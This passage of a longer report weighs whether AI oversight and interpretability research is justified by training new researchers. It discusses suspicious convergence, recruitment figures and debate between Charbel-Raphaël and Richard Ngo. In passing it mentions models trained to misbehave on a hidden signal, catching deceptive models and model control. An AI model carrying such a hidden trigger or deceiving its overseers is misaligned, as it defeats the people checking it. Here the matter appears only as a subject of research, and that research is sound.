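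Training is still a benefit despite this objection, since a failed project that trained two people wasted less than one that trained nobody. But if any project would bring the same benefit, it gives a critic who would have spent the money elsewhere no reason to change their mind.

A defender of the talent argument can narrow it to the skill most particular to oversight, planning for a dishonest party, which people seldom learn at a failed software company. The narrower claim is more interesting and can be shown wrong, but it covers fewer people. It excludes a co-author who mostly built the website and anyone whose later job has nothing to do with deception.

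Cotra's 2021 argument looks less like a rationalization than the general talent argument, because she named features that other safety research lacked. She expected the projects she proposed to suit people without rare mathematical gifts and to give reasonably good feedback. Both claims compare one kind of research with another, so evidence could count against them. Some did by 2023, when newcomers who wanted accessible technical work were mostly choosing interpretability, which she had not singled out for growth.

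### The people missing from the list

Success stories about oversight research are easy to collect, but nobody has compiled a list of people who tried it and gave up. Most of the careers traced earlier in this report also remain unchecked. A defender of the talent argument who names six people in senior posts may be sincere, since people who leave a field also tend to disappear from its websites and conferences and are therefore easy to overlook.

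Critics are selective with evidence too. Someone who thinks the research was wasted will remember the debate papers that no developer used and may forget CriticGPT. Defenders can say the OpenAI departures of 2024 spread the researchers' skills to new places, while critics can say the company lost its investment. Neither view will have much evidence behind it until somebody finds out what the less prominent researchers who left did next.

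Projects on a popular topic turn applicants away, and the field may lose some of these people as well as participants who leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people apply to a project, it accepts five, and two of those five enter AI safety because of it. If three of the 95 rejected applicants, about 3%, abandon the field because of the rejection, the field ends up with one fewer person. Some of the three might have met the same disappointment elsewhere, so the project may not be responsible for the whole loss. But a tally of alumni would show a gain of two, because it leaves out rejected applicants.

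### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about how people choose causes, gives the example of Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor tells him that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. Lewis calls this suspicious convergence, because what is best for one purpose is seldom also best for another, even when the two are related.

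The first of his two reasons is that people who push hard for either reliable findings or training eventually sacrifice the other. A year-long debate study that aims for reliable findings keeps the same design throughout and gives each task to whoever does it best, so the good programmer builds the website and never learns to write a question. A project meant to train people might instead run four small three-month studies, each led by a different newcomer. The newcomers would learn more, but the findings would be worse.

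The other reason is chance. Suppose every research topic has a score for findings and a score for training, both scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5, an invented but moderate figure. The topic with the best findings will also be the best for training a little under half the time with four topics to choose from, and about 30% of the time with ten. On average, it will be half as far above the mean for training as the best training topic. So research chosen for its findings would probably be decent training, but it would be surprising if it were the best available.

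Convergence is less surprising when there are few options or when the two scores are closely linked. A defender could argue for a close link, since a hard problem, an attentive mentor and an honest test help both the findings and the people. But a close link would weaken the talent argument, because disappointing findings would then be a reason to expect disappointing training. To excuse the project on the grounds that it trained people well, the defender would have to assume a weak link, which contradicts the case for choosing it.

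The talent argument can be defended by separating the quality of an experiment from its adoption. Developers may ignore a careful study because it solves a problem they don't yet have, and the people who ran it will have learned just as much as if it had been used. This defense is plausible for the New York debate study, which was careful and went largely unused, but less so for a project that nobody used because its design was poor.

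Lewis doesn't think bias settles the matter. Oliver might be biased and still be right, and Eleanor could learn from his reasons if she discounted them somewhat. Weaker claims also need less suspicion. For example, it would be odd if oversight research hadn't trained anyone well.

He suggests watching what people do after their reasons change. Someone who comes to believe that training is the main return on oversight research should choose different projects. She should pick topics that beginners can finish, spend more on mentors, and drop an elegant protocol if beginners would learn more from a duller one. If she keeps funding the same projects and only her justification is new, it probably has little influence on her decisions. The non-profit that Irving helped to found wants to work on oversight but, for now, without beginners who need a lot of mentoring. That would be a strange policy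 for people who saw training as the main return, and it suggests that they still want the findings.

Insiders may also know something that outsiders don't. People who have run debate experiments might rate the training highly because they saw its effects, or because they spent two years on it. Lewis's test for telling knowledge from bias is whether the insiders make better predictions. An evaluator could ask former oversight researchers and other safety researchers to forecast how many of this year's newcomers will hold safety jobs in 2028, and compare the forecasts with what happens.

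### The same dispute over interpretability

There was a similar argument about interpretability. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) reviewed the reasons people gave for studying the insides of models and rejected most of them. He thought people could probably achieve the goals of interpretability, such as catching a deceptive model, better without it. The best justification he could find was outreach, because interpretability fascinates technically minded people and so brings them into AI safety.

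The talent argument came from a critic, so it can't be a case of a field making excuses for itself. According to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, interpretability attracts recruits, but most of them would probably do better to work on something else once they arrive. The critic used interpretability in his own teaching and already had enough material for ten hours of classes, so he didn't need any more. The same problem applies to oversight. If debate attracts people because it is easy to explain and has some elegant theory, the 2018 paper can keep attracting them for years. Recruitment is therefore a much stronger reason to teach the subject than to fund another experiment.

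By his figures, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 at ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety, were on interpretability. Research weekends on the subject, run by Apart Research, drew about three times as many participants as those on other subjects. He saw this popularity as a problem, partly because competition for interpretability places at MATS was so strong that people tried hard, got rejected and lost motivation.

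Someone who had run the ARENA course replied that its final projects were meant to give people engineering practice and experience of working in a group. Participants had come away with mixed views of interpretability, but more consistently favourable views of technical safety research as a whole. Another commenter guessed that even if interpretability were useless, it would be valuable as an endless supply of puzzles for people to learn on. This is almost identical to the talent argument for scalable oversight. Since defenders of either field can use the argument, it doesn't give a funder a reason to choose one over the other.

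*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* contains a complaint similar to Lewis's. An earlier essay had listed 20 ways interpretability might help, and Charbel-Raphaël objected that it is very hard to pursue so many goals at once. He recommended pursuing each one directly. Applied to oversight, this means funders should pay for the best experiments if they want findings and the best training if they want researchers, without expecting one grant to be ideal for both. Combined grants can still make sense where the same mentor's time serves both purposes, which is common in research.

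When Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his own post more than a year later, he still leaned towards outreach, with some doubts. By then he saw two serious alternatives, better control of models and a better scientific understanding of them. Some research results had surprised him, including simple probes that caught models trained to misbehave on a hidden signal. So outreach looked most important when the findings looked worst, and it had stronger alternatives once they improved. That pattern fits a rationalization, but it also fits an honest estimate of which benefit is currently the largest. His review reads like an honest estimate, since he went through his old claims one by one and marked several as wrong.

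Richard Ngo, who later accused alignment researchers of finding convenient reasons for their work, defended interpretability in a 2023 comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post. He called the post's reasoning the wrong way to think about new science. He argued that big discoveries open up uses nobody could have described beforehand, and that Galileo would have struggled to say what astronomy was good for. Ngo did agree that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël answered that Ngo's argument would protect any research from any criticism, and that someone still has to compare the difficulties of different lines of work.

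Ngo's reply is a reasonable defence of the research findings. Debate may turn out to matter for systems that don't exist yet, and a critic in 2026 can't rule that out. The reply is a much weaker defence of claims about training, because within a few years we can learn whether a newcomer got a safety job, what she does there, and whether her colleagues think she is good at it. The Galileo example supports the claim that the value of the findings is unforeseeable, but not the claim that the training has already proved worthwhile.

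Part of the reply carries over, because it is hard to predict which skills will be useful. Few people in 2018 would have guessed that practice with debates might help someone test language models for a living. But the usefulness of skills people learn from interpretability or economics is also hard to predict.

Some interpretability researchers have since looked for a middle position. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* still defends research driven by curiosity, but warns that researchers easily fool themselves. It recommends testing ideas on tasks that are measurable now and believable stand-ins for the eventual goal. For training, one such task could be reviewing a flawed evaluation. If newcomers find no more flaws after a project than before, on an equally difficult test, the team should stop claiming that the project teaches people to catch a dishonest model.
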